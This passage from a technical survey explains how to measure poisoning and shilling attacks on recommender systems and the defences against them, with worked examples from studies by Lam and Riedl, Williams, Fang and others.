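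The 2002 version of power of attack performed worst. For nuke attacks on the item-based recommender with 100 fake profiles, it was 0.954 whether the profiles were random or average, even though random profiles raised the targets' predicted ratings and average profiles lowered them. For the push attacks it was at least 0.999, because the item-based recommender rarely predicts a 5. Lam and Riedl advise against using it as the only measure of an attack.

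They called the overall evidence mixed. The metrics usually moved in the same direction, and only a few cases showed a clear difference between the effects on predictions and on recommendations. They considered those cases enough to recommend a list-based metric for sites that mainly recommend items, and prediction shift for sites where predictions matter more.

The choice of metric also affects which films seem to need protection. With the user-based recommender, a film's number of ratings was strongly related to the change in its occupancy under a push attack by 100 average profiles (r² = 0.874) but not to its prediction shift, while its average rating was related only to its prediction shift. Lam and Riedl concluded from the occupancy result that new and obscure films are easy to push onto lists, and suggested obtaining early ratings for them from trusted sources.

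The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current systems. The disagreement between the metrics is more likely to persist, because prediction shift includes changes in an item's predicted rating even when the item stays far from the recommendation cut-off and the hit rate doesn't change.

### Overall accuracy as an alarm

Both metrics require the researcher to know the target. An operator who doesn't know it could look for a fall in overall accuracy, which the system probably measures already. A common accuracy measure for predicted ratings is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on test data. If the recommender predicts 4, 3 and 2 and the users give 5, 3 and 4, the MAE is (1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.

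Lam and Riedl measured MAE before and after each attack, training on 80% of the ratings and testing on the other 20%, with five different splits. MAE never rose by more than 0.023. When 25 random profiles pushed the target films on the user-based recommender, MAE rose by only 0.002, but the average number of target films per recommendation list rose from 0.57 to about 4.6.

The increase is small partly because the 22 targets together had only 10,010 ratings, or 1% of the data. If an attack made every prediction for those films one point worse and changed nothing else, MAE would rise by about 0.01. An attack on a single film would be even harder to notice. If a site has a million ratings and 300 of them are genuine ratings of the target, an extra error of one point on all 300 would raise MAE by 0.0003.

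MAE also doesn't distinguish harmless attacks from harmful ones. It rose by 0.010 in a nuke attack with 100 random profiles on the user-based recommender, which reduced the target films' occupancy by 32%. It rose by the same amount in a push attack with 100 average profiles on the item-based recommender, where occupancy increased by 117%.

Lam and Riedl judged the evidence insufficient to say whether MAE is useful for detection. Some of the increases were as large as the improvements that researchers often treat as significant when comparing recommenders. They suggested watching for sharp changes in MAE but warned that many effective attacks would not cause any. Users are also unlikely to notice the attacks. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and others in which people could detect deliberate shifts of one point on many items in a small set, but the average change in error in their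 own study was over 40 times smaller, and MovieLens displayed predictions only in half-point steps.

Newer measures of accuracy have the same weakness. The table shows the ordinary hit rate that *AlignPoison* reports for lists of ten, measured on user histories that do not activate the attack. The right-hand columns give the share of training histories that were fake.

| Data | No attack | 0.5% fake | 1% fake |
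|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Office products | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Short videos | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On both sets of products, accuracy was higher under the smaller attack than with no attack, so an operator who waited for accuracy to fall would have had no reason to investigate. Accuracy did fall on the short videos, but it fell less under the larger attack than under the smaller one, so the size of the drop would be a poor measure of the amount of poisoning.

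### Recommenders without predicted ratings

Prediction shift makes sense when the output is a rating on a fixed scale, because a shift of 0.5 on a five-point scale means roughly the same thing before and after the system retrains, and in two different systems. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, researchers use prediction shift for models that predict ratings. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* used it as recently as December 2024, alongside MAE for when there was no attack.

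Models that learn from clicks or purchases usually produce scores used only to rank items. If retraining adds 0.2 to every score, the prediction shift is 0.2 for every item, but no list changes. Doubling all the scores would double the shift without affecting anyone's recommendations. Even if a researcher standardised the scores first, the same change in score could have very different effects at the top and bottom of the ranking.

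Generative recommenders may provide no score for most items. The model in *AlignPoison* generates an identifier for the next item piece by piece, and a search procedure keeps the most probable identifiers. In one saved example, the user's history ended with a digital caliper. The target, a metal clamp, was absent from all 50 of the clean model's suggestions but ranked first after the poisoning. The recommendations clearly changed, but prediction shift cannot be calculated because the saved lists contain no earlier rating for the clamp.

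Recent papers therefore tend to report changes in recommendation lists. Zhang and colleagues group the common measures into changes in recommendation quality and changes in the output. Quality measures include the ordinary hit rate and NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. Researchers can apply the same formulas to the target item to measure how far the attack promoted it. They often choose unpopular targets, whose score without an attack is close to zero, and some then report only the score after the attack. This shortcut would exaggerate the effect on a popular target. If an attack raises the share of lists containing an item from 20% to 25%, it has added 5 percentage points, not 25.

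Many papers also drop the sign and report only the size of the change. In the results for industrial products, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.10, an unsigned change of 25%. A fall from 0.08 to 0.06 would also be reported as 25%. For a target item, readers need the sign to tell a successful push from one that backfired.

Changes in quality can also cancel out between users. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two users and lists of three items.

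| User | Relevant items | List before | List after | Relevant items in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 to 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 1, then 2 |
| v | 5 to 12 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, then 1 |

The total is three relevant recommendations both before and after, so the hit rate has not changed even though both users' lists have. Some researchers therefore compare the lists directly. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Each user's old and new lists share two items out of four, so the similarity is 0.5. Rank-biased overlap also takes the order into account, giving more weight to agreement near the top.

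Zhang and colleagues tested a bandwagon attack on a standard model using news data. The model's NDCG changed by only 2.9%, but 29% of users got a new top recommendation that had not been in their earlier list of 50. These new recommendations could have come from the attack or from the variation that comes with retraining.

Comparing lists requires no target, so it suits attacks meant to disrupt the whole system. It is less informative about attacks that promote an item. If an attack puts the target on every user's list of 20 in place of one other item, the target's hit rate rises from 0% to 100%, but the Jaccard similarity is still 19 ÷ 21, or 0.90. A retrained model that replaces three items on every list for reasons unrelated to an attack would score 17 ÷ 23, or 0.74, and would look more damaged.

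### Narrow attacks

An average over all users can hide an attack on a few of them. Lam and Riedl found that their attacks affected item-based recommenders much less and advised operators to prefer them, but suspected that attacks aimed at particular users would be more effective. A year later, Mobasher and colleagues tested this with a segment attack on horror fans, defined as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five films, including *Alien* and *Jaws*. They measured the effect on 50 of these users separately from the effect on all users.

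Prediction shift and hit rate were both much higher within the segment. The attack worked better on the item-based recommender than any other attack the researchers had examined, so the advice to prefer item-based systems depended partly on which users they averaged over. Williams found a similar pattern with a user-based recommender and wrote that there was "nothing remarkable" about the attack's average impact on all users. If 5% of users are horror fans and an attack raises their predictions by one point without affecting anyone else, the average shift across all users is only 0.05.

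*AlignPoison* studies a narrower attack, which promotes the target only to users whose most recent item is a particular trigger. When fakes made up 0.5% of the training histories for industrial products, the target's hit rate in lists of ten rose by 36.7 points. This figure covers only histories that end with the trigger. If such histories made up 1% of the site's traffic and nothing changed for other users, the overall increase would be 0.01 × 36.7, or about 0.4 points.

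Most of the effect came from placing the trigger immediately before the target. When the same amount of fake data had randomly chosen items there instead, the hit rate on the same kind of history rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 19.9 points with the trigger. Someone who tested only the random items might have concluded that the model was safe from attacks of this size.

*AlignPoison* notes that a rise on triggered histories does not rule out gains for the target elsewhere. The paper's test of ordinary accuracy does not rule them out either, because it counts how often the model recommends the item a user actually chose next, not how often it recommends the target. The estimate of 0.4 points could therefore be too low. A researcher could check by also measuring the target's hit rate on histories without the trigger and weighting the two results by their shares of real traffic.

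Whether the 36.7 or the 0.4 is the better figure depends on the purpose. On a site with 10,000 users, a rise of 0.4 points means the target appears on about 37 more users' lists, whether those users all viewed the trigger or are scattered across the site, so the overall figure is adequate for estimating total exposure. But 37 people who have just looked at a related product may be much more likely to buy than 37 chosen at random, so the overall figure may understate the attack's value to a seller.

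The average can also hide opposite effects. If an attack raises the target item's predicted rating by one point for half of the users and lowers it by one point for the rest, the prediction shift is zero. Lam and Riedl saw something like this in small examples with the item-based recommender, where an attack that pushed an item for some users nuked it for others. They thought it might explain why random nuke attacks had raised the targets' predictions. Researchers can reveal such cancellation by reporting the share of predictions that rose by more than, say, half a point and the share that fell by more than that. This is close to O'Mahony's stability metric, which many later papers replaced with the average shift.

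### The known target and the clean model

To calculate either metric, a researcher needs to know which item the attacker targeted and what the recommender would have done without the fake data. Both are easy to get in a staged attack, because the researcher chooses the target and can compare a model trained on the original data with one trained on the poisoned data.

Even then, the attack may not have caused all of the difference. Many neural models give slightly different recommendations when trained twice on the same data, because training begins from random values. If the target's hit rate differs by 0.3 points between two clean models, a rise of 0.4 points after an attack is weak evidence of harm. Training a third model, also on the clean data, would show how much variation to expect.

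An operator cannot calculate a prediction shift, because it has no confirmed target and no model trained on data that is certain to be free of fakes. Lam and Riedl were in this position, since their research group ran MovieLens. A long-term user was convinced that people were planting ratings for new films, so Lam and Riedl searched the data for signs of it and found none.

The nearest substitute is to compare this week's recommendations with last week's for every item. But a film's hit rate can also rise because it won an award or appeared on television, and last week's model may already contain fake data from a slow attack. Checking many items also produces false leads by chance. If an operator investigates every film whose hit rate moves by an amount that chance alone would produce one week in 1,000, a catalogue of 3,404 films will still yield about three false leads a week.

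## Measuring what the attack still achieves after the defence acts

An operator who installs a defence needs to know how much of the attack's effect remains and what harm the defence does when nobody is attacking. Answering both questions requires running the same experiment four times, retraining the recommender from scratch each time.

### The four runs

The table continues the film-site example in which an attack put the target film on 850 users' lists instead of 50. The last column shows the ordinary hit rate for test items, which measures recommendation quality.

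| Run | Data | Defence | Users who see the target | Test items in the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | genuine users | off | 50 | 20.0% |
| Attacked | genuine and fake users | off | 850 | 19.9% |
| Defended | genuine and fake users | on | 250 | 19.7% |
| Clean with defence | genuine users | on | 40 | 19.5% |

The first three runs give the share of harm removed:

share of harm removed = (attacked − defended) ÷ (attacked − clean)

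In this example, the score is (850 − 250) ÷ (850 − 50), or 75%. A defence that does nothing scores 0%, one that returns the target to its clean level scores 100%, and one that increases the attack's effect scores below 0%. The formula also works for prediction shift, where the clean value is zero by definition, and for nuke attacks, where the numerator and denominator are both negative.

The residual impact is the effect that remains, in this case 200 extra users or 2 percentage points. Researchers should report it next to the share removed, because removing 90% of an attack that reached 5,000 users leaves 500 affected, while removing half of one that reached 100 leaves 50.

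Collateral loss is the recommendation quality lost when the defence runs on clean data, here 20.0% − 19.5%, or half a percentage point. It can't be calculated from the defended run, where quality depends on both the fakes that remain and the genuine users the defence removed. If attacks are rare, the system incurs this loss nearly all the time.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar measure called robustness improvement, but their printed formula is 1 − (defended − clean) ÷ (attacked − defended). On the film site it gives 67% instead of 75%. If the defence had left the target on 450 lists, it would have removed half of the harm, but the printed formula would give zero. The two formulas agree only when the defence removes all of the harm, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing results across papers.

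### Why recall does not determine the remaining harm

It is tempting to assume that a detector that catches three quarters of the fakes removes three quarters of the harm. Lam and Riedl's 2004 results show how wrong this can be. On their user-based recommender, 100 average profiles pushed the target films' predicted ratings up by 1.300 points, and 25 such profiles pushed them up by 1.032. If a detector removes 75 of the 100 and the rest behave like an attack of 25, then

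share of harm removed = (1.300 − 1.032) ÷ 1.300 = 21%

The first 25 fake profiles cause nearly four fifths of the shift, probably because a prediction cannot exceed 5 and only a limited number of neighbours count towards it, which leaves later fakes less to change. To halve the shift, a detector would have to reduce it to 0.65. Even if the shift were proportional to the number of fakes below 25, no more than 15 could remain, which requires 85% recall. If the curve also flattens below 25, as it does between 25 and 100, the required recall is higher.

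The opposite can also happen, because some fakes have almost no influence. The recommender that Williams tested ignores any neighbour whose similarity is below 0.1, so a fake profile that resembles nobody affects no predictions. Suppose 40 of the film site's 100 fakes resemble many genuine users and the other 60 resemble none. A detector that catches only the 40 removes all of the harm with a recall of 40%, while one that catches only the 60 has a recall of 60% but removes none of the harm.

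### Williams's tests with and without the detector

In 2006, Williams measured both the harm and the benefit of adding a detector to a recommender. To measure the harm, Williams compared the recommender with and without the detector on data with no attack. The detector wrongly excluded about 3% of the genuine users, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772. The difference was not statistically significant, and Williams concluded that adding the detector would not significantly affect accuracy.

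That conclusion is reasonable for the average prediction, but it is weaker evidence about recommendation lists, which changed a great deal in Lam and Riedl's experiments while MAE barely changed. The average may also hide a loss for a few people. If the whole increase fell on 3% of the predictions, the error in each of those would grow by a tenth of a star. Users with unusual tastes are the most likely to be affected, since the detector is more likely to exclude the eccentric neighbours their recommendations depend on.

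To measure the benefit of detection, Williams compared prediction shifts with and without it, using short fake profiles because these were the hardest to detect. Without a defence, an attack size of 5% raised the target's predicted rating by 1.4 points, enough to take a film from the overall average of 3.6 to the maximum of 5. The older algorithm by Chirita and others halved the shift from small average attacks despite its low recall, but did less well against random attacks. Williams's classifier left a smaller shift than Chirita's algorithm for both types of attack, except when the attacks were so large that the fake profiles began to look normal.

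The ranking of the two detectors also depended on the attack. The classifier did worse than Chirita's algorithm against small segment attacks, which even at very low attack sizes did as much harm as a 5% average attack. At attack sizes of 3% and above, the classifier almost neutralised segment attacks, except when they were very large. A single figure for the share of harm removed would not have shown this reversal.

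Williams then altered the fake profiles to make them harder to recognise. For short profiles in an average attack, recall fell by more than 37%, but on an undefended recommender the altered profiles did nearly as much harm as the originals. Recall alone would have revealed the evasion, but the undefended runs were needed to show that attackers could evade the detector without weakening the attack much.

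### Removing flagged users and recomputing the hit rate

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, give enough figures to work through the target's hit rate in all four runs. Their recommender links users to the items they have rated and suggests the items that a random walk from the user reaches most often. For each attack, they trained a classifier on 150 fake and 150 genuine users, removed everyone it flagged and recomputed the recommendations. The recommender and the detector are both from an earlier generation, so the results are now useful mainly for showing how recall relates to harm.

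In a dataset of video ratings, randomly chosen target items appeared in 0.19% of users' top-ten lists before any attack. The table shows the results of five of the tests.

| Attack | Attack size | Recall | Hit rate without detector | Hit rate with detector | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 79% | 1.85% | 0.58% | 77% |
| Co-visitation | 0.5% | 79% | 1.80% | 0.25% | 96% |
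| Random | 1% | 72% | 3.77% | 0.87% | 81% |
| Random | 5% | 49% | 26.92% | 15.30% | 43% |
| The paper's own | 5% | 50% | 29.66% | 17.88% | 40% |

In the top two rows, the detector caught the same share of fakes but removed 77% of the harm in one case and 96% in the other. The remaining hit rates are small, so part of that gap may be chance. The share of harm removed was higher than recall in the 1% random attack and lower in both 5% attacks.

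In these results, the fakes that survived detection apparently did more harm than a fresh attack of similar size. When the number of random profiles was 3% of the number of genuine users, the detector missed 38% of the fakes, leaving an attack of about 1.1%. The target's hit rate was then 7.1%, compared with 3.8% for a fresh random attack of 1%. The features that make a fake hard to detect may also bring it closer to genuine users, or each fake may have counted for more after the detector removed about 7% of the genuine users. An operator who estimates the remaining harm from the number of missed fakes could therefore underestimate it by a factor of nearly two.

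Even with no attack under way, the detector removed recommendations of the target items that came from genuine users' activity. Switching it on cut these items' hit rate from 0.19% to 0.08% on the video data and from 0.22% to zero on the film data.

This makes the share of harm removed hard to interpret. A random attack of 0.5% raised the hit rate on the film data from 0.22% to 0.28%. The detector reduced the hit rate to zero, so the formula gives the share of harm removed as 467%. In such cases, it is better to subtract the matching clean run from each attacked run. The attack added 0.06 percentage points without the detector and nothing with it, so the detector removed 100% of the attack's effect. It also removed all of the items' legitimate exposure.

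Fang and colleagues calculate the defended hit rates only over the genuine users who remain. The 4% to 7% whom the detector wrongly excluded no longer receive personal recommendations, and the paper suggests showing them popular items instead. The hit rate omits their loss, so a full account of collateral loss would have to include it.

### Recent detectors and what their tests leave out

Li and colleagues report how well the recommender served its users before the attack, after it, and after SemanticShield had removed the flagged profiles. The table gives the percentage of test items that appeared in users' top-50 lists. The attacked and defended figures are averages over six attacks.

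| Data | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Share of lost quality regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 34.654 | 34.337 | 34.499 | 51% |
| MIND news | 11.542 | 11.513 | 11.503 | −34% |
| Amazon clothing | 2.573 | 2.468 | 2.550 | 78% |

On MovieLens, SemanticShield caught every fake user and wrongly flagged only about four of the 6,040 genuine ones. The remaining data were almost identical to the clean data, yet the recommender regained only half of the quality it had lost. The most likely explanation is variation between training runs. If so, chance accounts for about 0.16 points, half the attack's apparent effect, and the changes on the news data are too small to interpret.

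The figures show that poisoning and defence both had little effect on general quality, but they don't measure how often the target items appeared, which is what the attackers were trying to change. Li and colleagues also did not report a run with the detector on clean data. With so few false alarms, the detector probably reduces recommendation quality only slightly on these datasets, but their experiment does not measure this.

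*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, measures the targets directly. Its system looks for users whose data the model learns unusually quickly and identifies the items they have in common. It then estimates how likely each user and item is to be part of an attack, and uses these estimates to reduce their weight in training. On LightGCN, it cut the targets' hit rate to zero for all 12 attacks on all three datasets. It did the same for two of the strongest attacks on four other recommenders, where the targets' hit rates had ranged from 1.8% to 9.5%.

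A preliminary experiment explains the decision not to simply delete suspicious data. Of the 5% of the data that the model had learned most easily, 81% was fake. Target items still appeared in the recommendations after this 5% was deleted, because some fakes remained and the model could learn from them over a long enough training period. More aggressive deletion reduced recommendation quality by as much as 41%.

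A hit rate of zero could mean that the defence restored the target items to normal or that it suppressed them altogether. All the targets were unpopular and had a hit rate of zero before the attack, so both outcomes would give the same score. Suppression is a real possibility because Trust-GRS gives no weight to items it has classified as fake when the model combines information from neighbouring users and items. Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by including some targets that already appear in genuine users' recommendations. If an attack raises such an item from 2% of lists to 10%, a good defence should bring it back to 2%.

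Mu and colleagues describe the effect of Trust-GRS on clean data as minimal. Under attack, the loss in recommendation quality depended on how readily it classified items as fake. On MovieLens, three of the strongest attacks still had some effect at a threshold of 0.8, but none did at 0.6. Lowering the threshold further brought no benefit in those tests and reduced recommendation quality by up to 31% under one attack. The researchers could see where the harm reached zero because they knew the targets. An operator who does not know them has to choose a threshold without that information, and may either leave some of the attack in place or give up much more quality than necessary.

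### Defences that flag nobody

Robust training makes the recommender itself less sensitive to bad data. A common form, adversarial training, adds a second term to the error that the model tries to minimise:

total error = ordinary error + λ × largest error under any small disturbance

The disturbance, which has a fixed maximum size, can be a change to the model's internal numbers or to its training data. λ sets the weight given to worst-case performance relative to ordinary performance. Because this defence produces no flags, only impact metrics apply, but the researcher can still make all four runs by switching the training method on and off.

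Zhang and colleagues compared robust training with detection on news data under a bandwagon attack. They used matrix factorisation, which describes users and items with learned numbers, and SASRec, which learns from the order of each user's choices. The table gives the attack's effect on the target's NDCG and each system's ordinary NDCG on clean data.

| Recommender | Defence | Effect on target | Share of harm removed | Quality on clean data |
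|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | none | 0.055 | – | 0.69 |
| Matrix factorisation | GraphRfi (detection) | 0.050 | 9% | 0.67 |
| Matrix factorisation | APT (robust training) | 0.046 | 16% | 0.65 |
| Matrix factorisation | PamaCF (robust training) | 0.006 | 89% | 0.71 |
| SASRec | none | 0.083 | – | 6.50 |
| SASRec | LoRec (detection) | 0.003 | 96% | 6.52 |
| SASRec | APR (robust training) | 0.088 | −6% | 6.14 |
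| SASRec | ADVTrain (robust training) | 0.104 | −25% | 6.33 |

Two of the robust training methods, APR and ADVTrain, left the target better promoted than it was with no defence, although APR removed about half of the attack's effect on matrix factorisation. ADVTrain improved stability, since the general quality of its recommendations changed by only 0.5% under attack, compared with 2.5% for the undefended model. But the attacker's item gained a quarter more than it did without the defence.

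The last column shows how much recommendation quality is lost as a side effect of each defence. APT reduced the quality of matrix factorisation by about 6%, while PamaCF did not reduce it at all. APR also reduced the quality of SASRec by about 6%, but SASRec's results varied by a similar amount between repeated runs, so this loss may be noise.

PamaCF did less well against newer attacks. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested it on MovieLens with an attack size of 1%, along with APT and a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to remove suspicious users. Across six attacks and two recommenders, no defence reduced the targets' hit rate by more than 19%, and one reduced it by only 1%.

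Those percentages understate how well the defences work, because some users would have seen the targets anyway. A hit here means that at least one of five targets appears in a user's top ten. The defence tests include no clean run, but elsewhere the paper reports that one of the same attacks, RevAdv, raised the hit rate by 22% on LightGCN and by 16% on BPR, a form of matrix factorisation. Those increases imply clean rates of about 1.52% and 1.08%, which the table uses to estimate the share of harm removed for a strengthened version of RevAdv.

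| Recommender | Defence | Hit rate of the targets | Fall in hit rate | Estimated share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | none | 2.59% | – | – |
| LightGCN | PCA | 2.41% | 7% | 17% |
| LightGCN | APT | 2.53% | 2% | 6% |
| LightGCN | PamaCF | 2.16% | 17% | 40% |
| BPR | none | 1.81% | – | – |
| BPR | PCA | 1.62% | 10% | 26% |
| BPR | APT | 1.54% | 15% | 37% |
| BPR | PamaCF | 1.46% | 19% | 48% |

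Even on this more generous measure, more than half of the harm remained in every case, whereas PamaCF had removed 89% of the harm in the bandwagon test. The two studies also used different data and recommenders, so the attack may not explain the whole gap, but the result against one old attack was clearly a poor guide to the results in the other study.

### Measured results and certified guarantees

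Zhang and colleagues define a robust recommender as one whose performance changes by no more than a set amount under every disturbance up to a given size. Experiments can show that a system fails this definition but not that it meets it, because nobody can try every possible attack. A certified guarantee instead gives a mathematical bound on the worst case.

The certified method in their survey applies to factorisation machines, which predict a user's interest from a list of yes-or-no features and the interactions between pairs of features. Suppose the model gives an item a score of 0.8 and recommends anything above zero. If the method proves that changing any two features can lower the score by at most 0.5, the score stays at 0.3 or higher and the recommendation is certified for two changes. If the bound for three changes is 0.9, the recommendation is not certified for three, though three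 changes might still fail to remove it because the true worst case may be milder than the bound. A researcher can report the share of recommendations certified at each number of changes.

Unlike a measured result, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only changes to the features of one input to an already trained model. An attacker who adds 100 fake users changes the training data and therefore the model, which the certificate does not address. A guarantee against poisoning would have to be something like "no set of 100 fake profiles can add the target to more than 50 lists". Zhang and colleagues left the certified method out of their comparison because it works only for factorisation machines.

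Certified and measured figures should also go in separate table columns, because a certified figure is an upper limit for any attack the certificate covers, while a measured figure reflects only the attacks tried. A system certified to keep the target item's gain to at most 500 extra recommendation lists may be safer than one in which the target gained 50 in an experiment, if the experiment tried only one weak attack.

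### Crediting the right cause

A low residual impact does not prove that the detector worked. Suppose the target ends up on 55 of the film site's lists, compared with 50 on clean data. The detector may have removed the harmful profiles, but the result would look the same if the recommender was hard to manipulate or the attack was weak. The attacked run, with the defence off, shows whether the defence made the difference. If the target reached 850 lists in that run, the defence prevented most of the attack's effect, whereas a count of 57 would mean the attack had little effect even without the defence.

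Weak attacks are common in published tests. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a random attack changed the targets' top-20 hit rate on LightGCN from 4.17% to 4.16%. On the four other recommenders, it raised the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Even a detector that flagged nobody would appear to leave no residual harm from this attack. But a random attack of the same size multiplied the hit rate by 20 in tests on video data by Fang and colleagues, who think sparse data are easier to attack. Attacks of the same type and size can therefore differ widely in effect, so the effect needs to be measured on the system under test.

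The same problem affects part of the Trust-GRS evaluation. With about 300 fake accounts (an attack size of 5%), most of the undefended attacks on LightGCN with MovieLens data gave the targets a hit rate of about 0.2%, or roughly 12 of 6,040 users. Reducing that rate to zero is much weaker evidence for the defence than the results on the other recommenders, where it reduced hit rates of up to 9.5% to zero.

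When the attacked run shows little harm, the researcher can check whether the attack or the recommender is responsible by using the same fake profiles on a different recommender. Xie and colleagues did this with the strengthened RevAdv attack, which added 2.25 percentage points to the targets' top-20 hit rate on LightGCN but only 0.58 on SGL, a related model with an extra training objective. A detector on LightGCN would have to remove 74% of the harm just to match SGL with no defence. Comparing the attack's residual impact under one detector on LightGCN with that under another on SGL would therefore be unfair to the first.

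The four runs are not enough when a defence both changes the recommender and adds a detector. Williams combined the classifier with a rule that reduces a neighbour's influence if the two users have rated fewer than 50 items in common. With both in place, the largest prediction shift from any tested 1% attack was 0.06, compared with 0.86 on the basic recommender. To separate the detector's effect from the rule's, a researcher also has to run the modified recommender without the detector.

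Williams did so, and the rule alone greatly reduced the effect of short fake profiles but hardly affected long ones. The classifier recognised long profiles easily but missed many short ones. Because each measure stopped the attacks that got past the other, crediting the whole improvement to the classifier would mislead an operator who planned to install it without the rule.

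## Where the labels come from and what simulated attacks leave out

Precision, recall and the false alarm rate depend on labels that mark each profile as fake or genuine. Measuring detection delay also requires knowing when the attack began, and measuring prediction shift requires knowing its target. A researcher who stages an attack knows all of this, but labels for real data have to come from another source.

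| Source of labels | Fakes it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles that the researcher injects | every fake in the staged attack | fakes already in the data count as genuine |
| A platform's enforcement records | accounts that the platform caught | fakes that the platform missed count as genuine |
| Human judgement | profiles that look fake to a person | people make mistakes and may have little evidence |
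| Investigation of flagged users in unlabelled data | some of the users whom the detector flagged | nobody knows how many fakes the detector missed |

Enforcement records describe real attacks, but they also contain the platform's mistakes. If a new detector finds 50 fakes that the platform missed, they count as 50 false alarms, while a detector that copies the platform's decisions gets a perfect score. Researchers also seldom have such records. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, the field lacks real data on fraudulent users and relies on simulated data, which cannot guarantee that a defence will work on a live site.

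### Is the original data clean?

Labels made by injecting fake profiles are correct only if the original data contained no fakes. Lam and Riedl looked for shilling of new films on MovieLens and found none, which is some reassurance about the most familiar test data. But they could find only patterns they recognised, and they warned that their own systems might already be under successful, undetected attack.

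It is less safe to assume that marketplace ratings are genuine, because sellers can profit directly from false ones. Lam and Riedl mention that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice by 2004, and that some eBay users bought good feedback. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues inject fake data into public datasets but question the assumption that those datasets were clean to begin with.

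Suppose 100 of the film site's 10,000 "genuine" users are fakes left by an earlier attacker. The researcher injects another 100 and runs the detector from the running example, which has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The older fakes' effect on its scores depends on whether it can detect them.

| Older fakes caught | Total flags | Measured precision | True precision | Measured recall | True recall |
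|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 289 | 33% | 66% | 95% | 95% |
| none | 194 | 49% | 49% | 95% | 47.5% |

In the first row, the hidden fakes halve the measured precision and raise the measured false alarm rate from 1% to 1.9%. Even a perfect detector would have a measured precision of 50%, because half of the fakes it flagged would be labelled as genuine. In the second row, measured precision is accurate but measured recall is twice the true value. Training on older fakes labelled as genuine can move a detector towards the second row, because it learns not to flag similar profiles.

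A researcher can test for this by having someone inspect a sample of the apparent false alarms. In the first row, about half would turn out to be fake.

### Labels from retailers and students

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Detect Professional Malicious User with Metric Learning in Recommender Systems*, obtained labels for real users of two Chinese shopping sites, Taobao and Jingdong. The paper studies customers who leave bad feedback to extort money from retailers. To avoid detection, these customers may give a high rating with a negative review, or a low rating with a positive one.

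The detector, MMD, estimates how positive each review is on a scale from 1 to 5 and compares this with a score derived from the ratings. It first selects users whose two scores differ by at least 3.5 points on at least 70% of their items. It then learns what these users have in common and looks for others like them.

The labels came from a website where retailers post the IDs of customers they accuse. For each site, Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 50 of these customers and 450 normal users. They did not report precision, so the precision in the last two rows of the table is calculated from their other results.

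| | Taobao | Jingdong |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the full dataset | 10,121 | 8,031 |
| Share labelled malicious | 9.31% | 10.71% |
| Recall in the test | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Specificity in the test | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Precision in the test | 89% | 91% |
| Precision at an attack size of 1% | 42% | 47% |

The paper's "F-score" combines recall with specificity instead of precision. It is 96.3% for Taobao and would stay the same no matter how rare malicious users were. The usual F-measure would be about 91% in the test and 58% at an attack size of 1%.

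Unlike enforcement records, retailers' accusations can include people the platform missed. Xu and colleagues say Taobao had missed some of the users their detector found. However, a retailer may accuse an honest customer who writes harsh reviews, and a malicious customer whom nobody reported counts as normal. The accusations also concern extortion, so a recall of 94% is weak evidence of how well the detector would find profiles planted to promote a product.

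The detector also had little text per user. The Taobao users had written an average of 1.06 reviews each, so the decision about many of them may have depended on a single review.

Xu and colleagues had no labels for Amazon and Yelp, so they assumed that no existing users were malicious and added 50 artificial malicious users to 450 real users from each site. Recall was 92.1% on Amazon and 98% on Yelp, close to the results for the customers whom retailers had accused. This suggests that the artificial malicious users resembled real ones in the respects the detector measures, although the researchers chose its thresholds using results on the same four datasets.

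The assumption that Amazon and Yelp had no malicious users seems doubtful, given a share of about 10% on the other two sites. If 10% of the 450 Amazon users were also malicious, and the detector caught 92% of them, it would have flagged at least 41 users assumed to be normal. It flagged about 14, based on the reported specificity of 97.0%. Either malicious users are much rarer on Amazon, or the detector misses most of the real ones there.

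Xu and colleagues also proposed using human judgement where labels are missing, but they only report a result for users who already had labels. Twenty students examined 50 Taobao users without knowing that retailers had accused exactly half of them. On average, the students agreed with the labels for 24 of the 25 users in each group. The detector agreed with the labels for 23 of the accused users and 24 of the normal ones.

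That result supports the retailers' labels, because people who had nothing to gain reached almost the same verdicts. But students would not be a good source of labels for rare attacks. If they wrongly suspected 4% of genuine users on the film site, they would label 400 genuine users and 96 fakes as malicious, so only 19% of the users they flagged would be fake. They would probably do worse on profiles that contain ratings but no reviews, which give a person much less to judge.

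Finally, Xu and colleagues tried a test that needs no labels. They removed the 50 users the detector had flagged and compared the recommender's performance with its performance after removing 50 random users. Removing the flagged users raised the ordinary hit rate by 28.7% more on average. But people with eccentric tastes are also hard to predict, so the improvement does not show that the flagged users were malicious. If the researchers removed the flagged users before setting aside the test data, as their description suggests, the test may also have become easier.

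### Attacks designed to be hard to detect

Feng and colleagues tested their detector, STOP, on attacks that use few fake profiles and imitate genuine behaviour. STOP links users who have rated at least ten of the same items and removes links that look accidental. It then learns how far genuine users normally are from a central point and flags anyone too far from it or too close to it.

The researchers created 450 poisoned datasets from MovieLens, FilmTrust and the Chinese review site Douban, with most attack sizes between 0.35% and 1.65%. The table shows results for two of the newer attacks, AIA and AUSH, on MovieLens data at an attack size of 1%, or about 60 fake profiles. The researchers chose the target items at random, and each figure is an average over four profile lengths.

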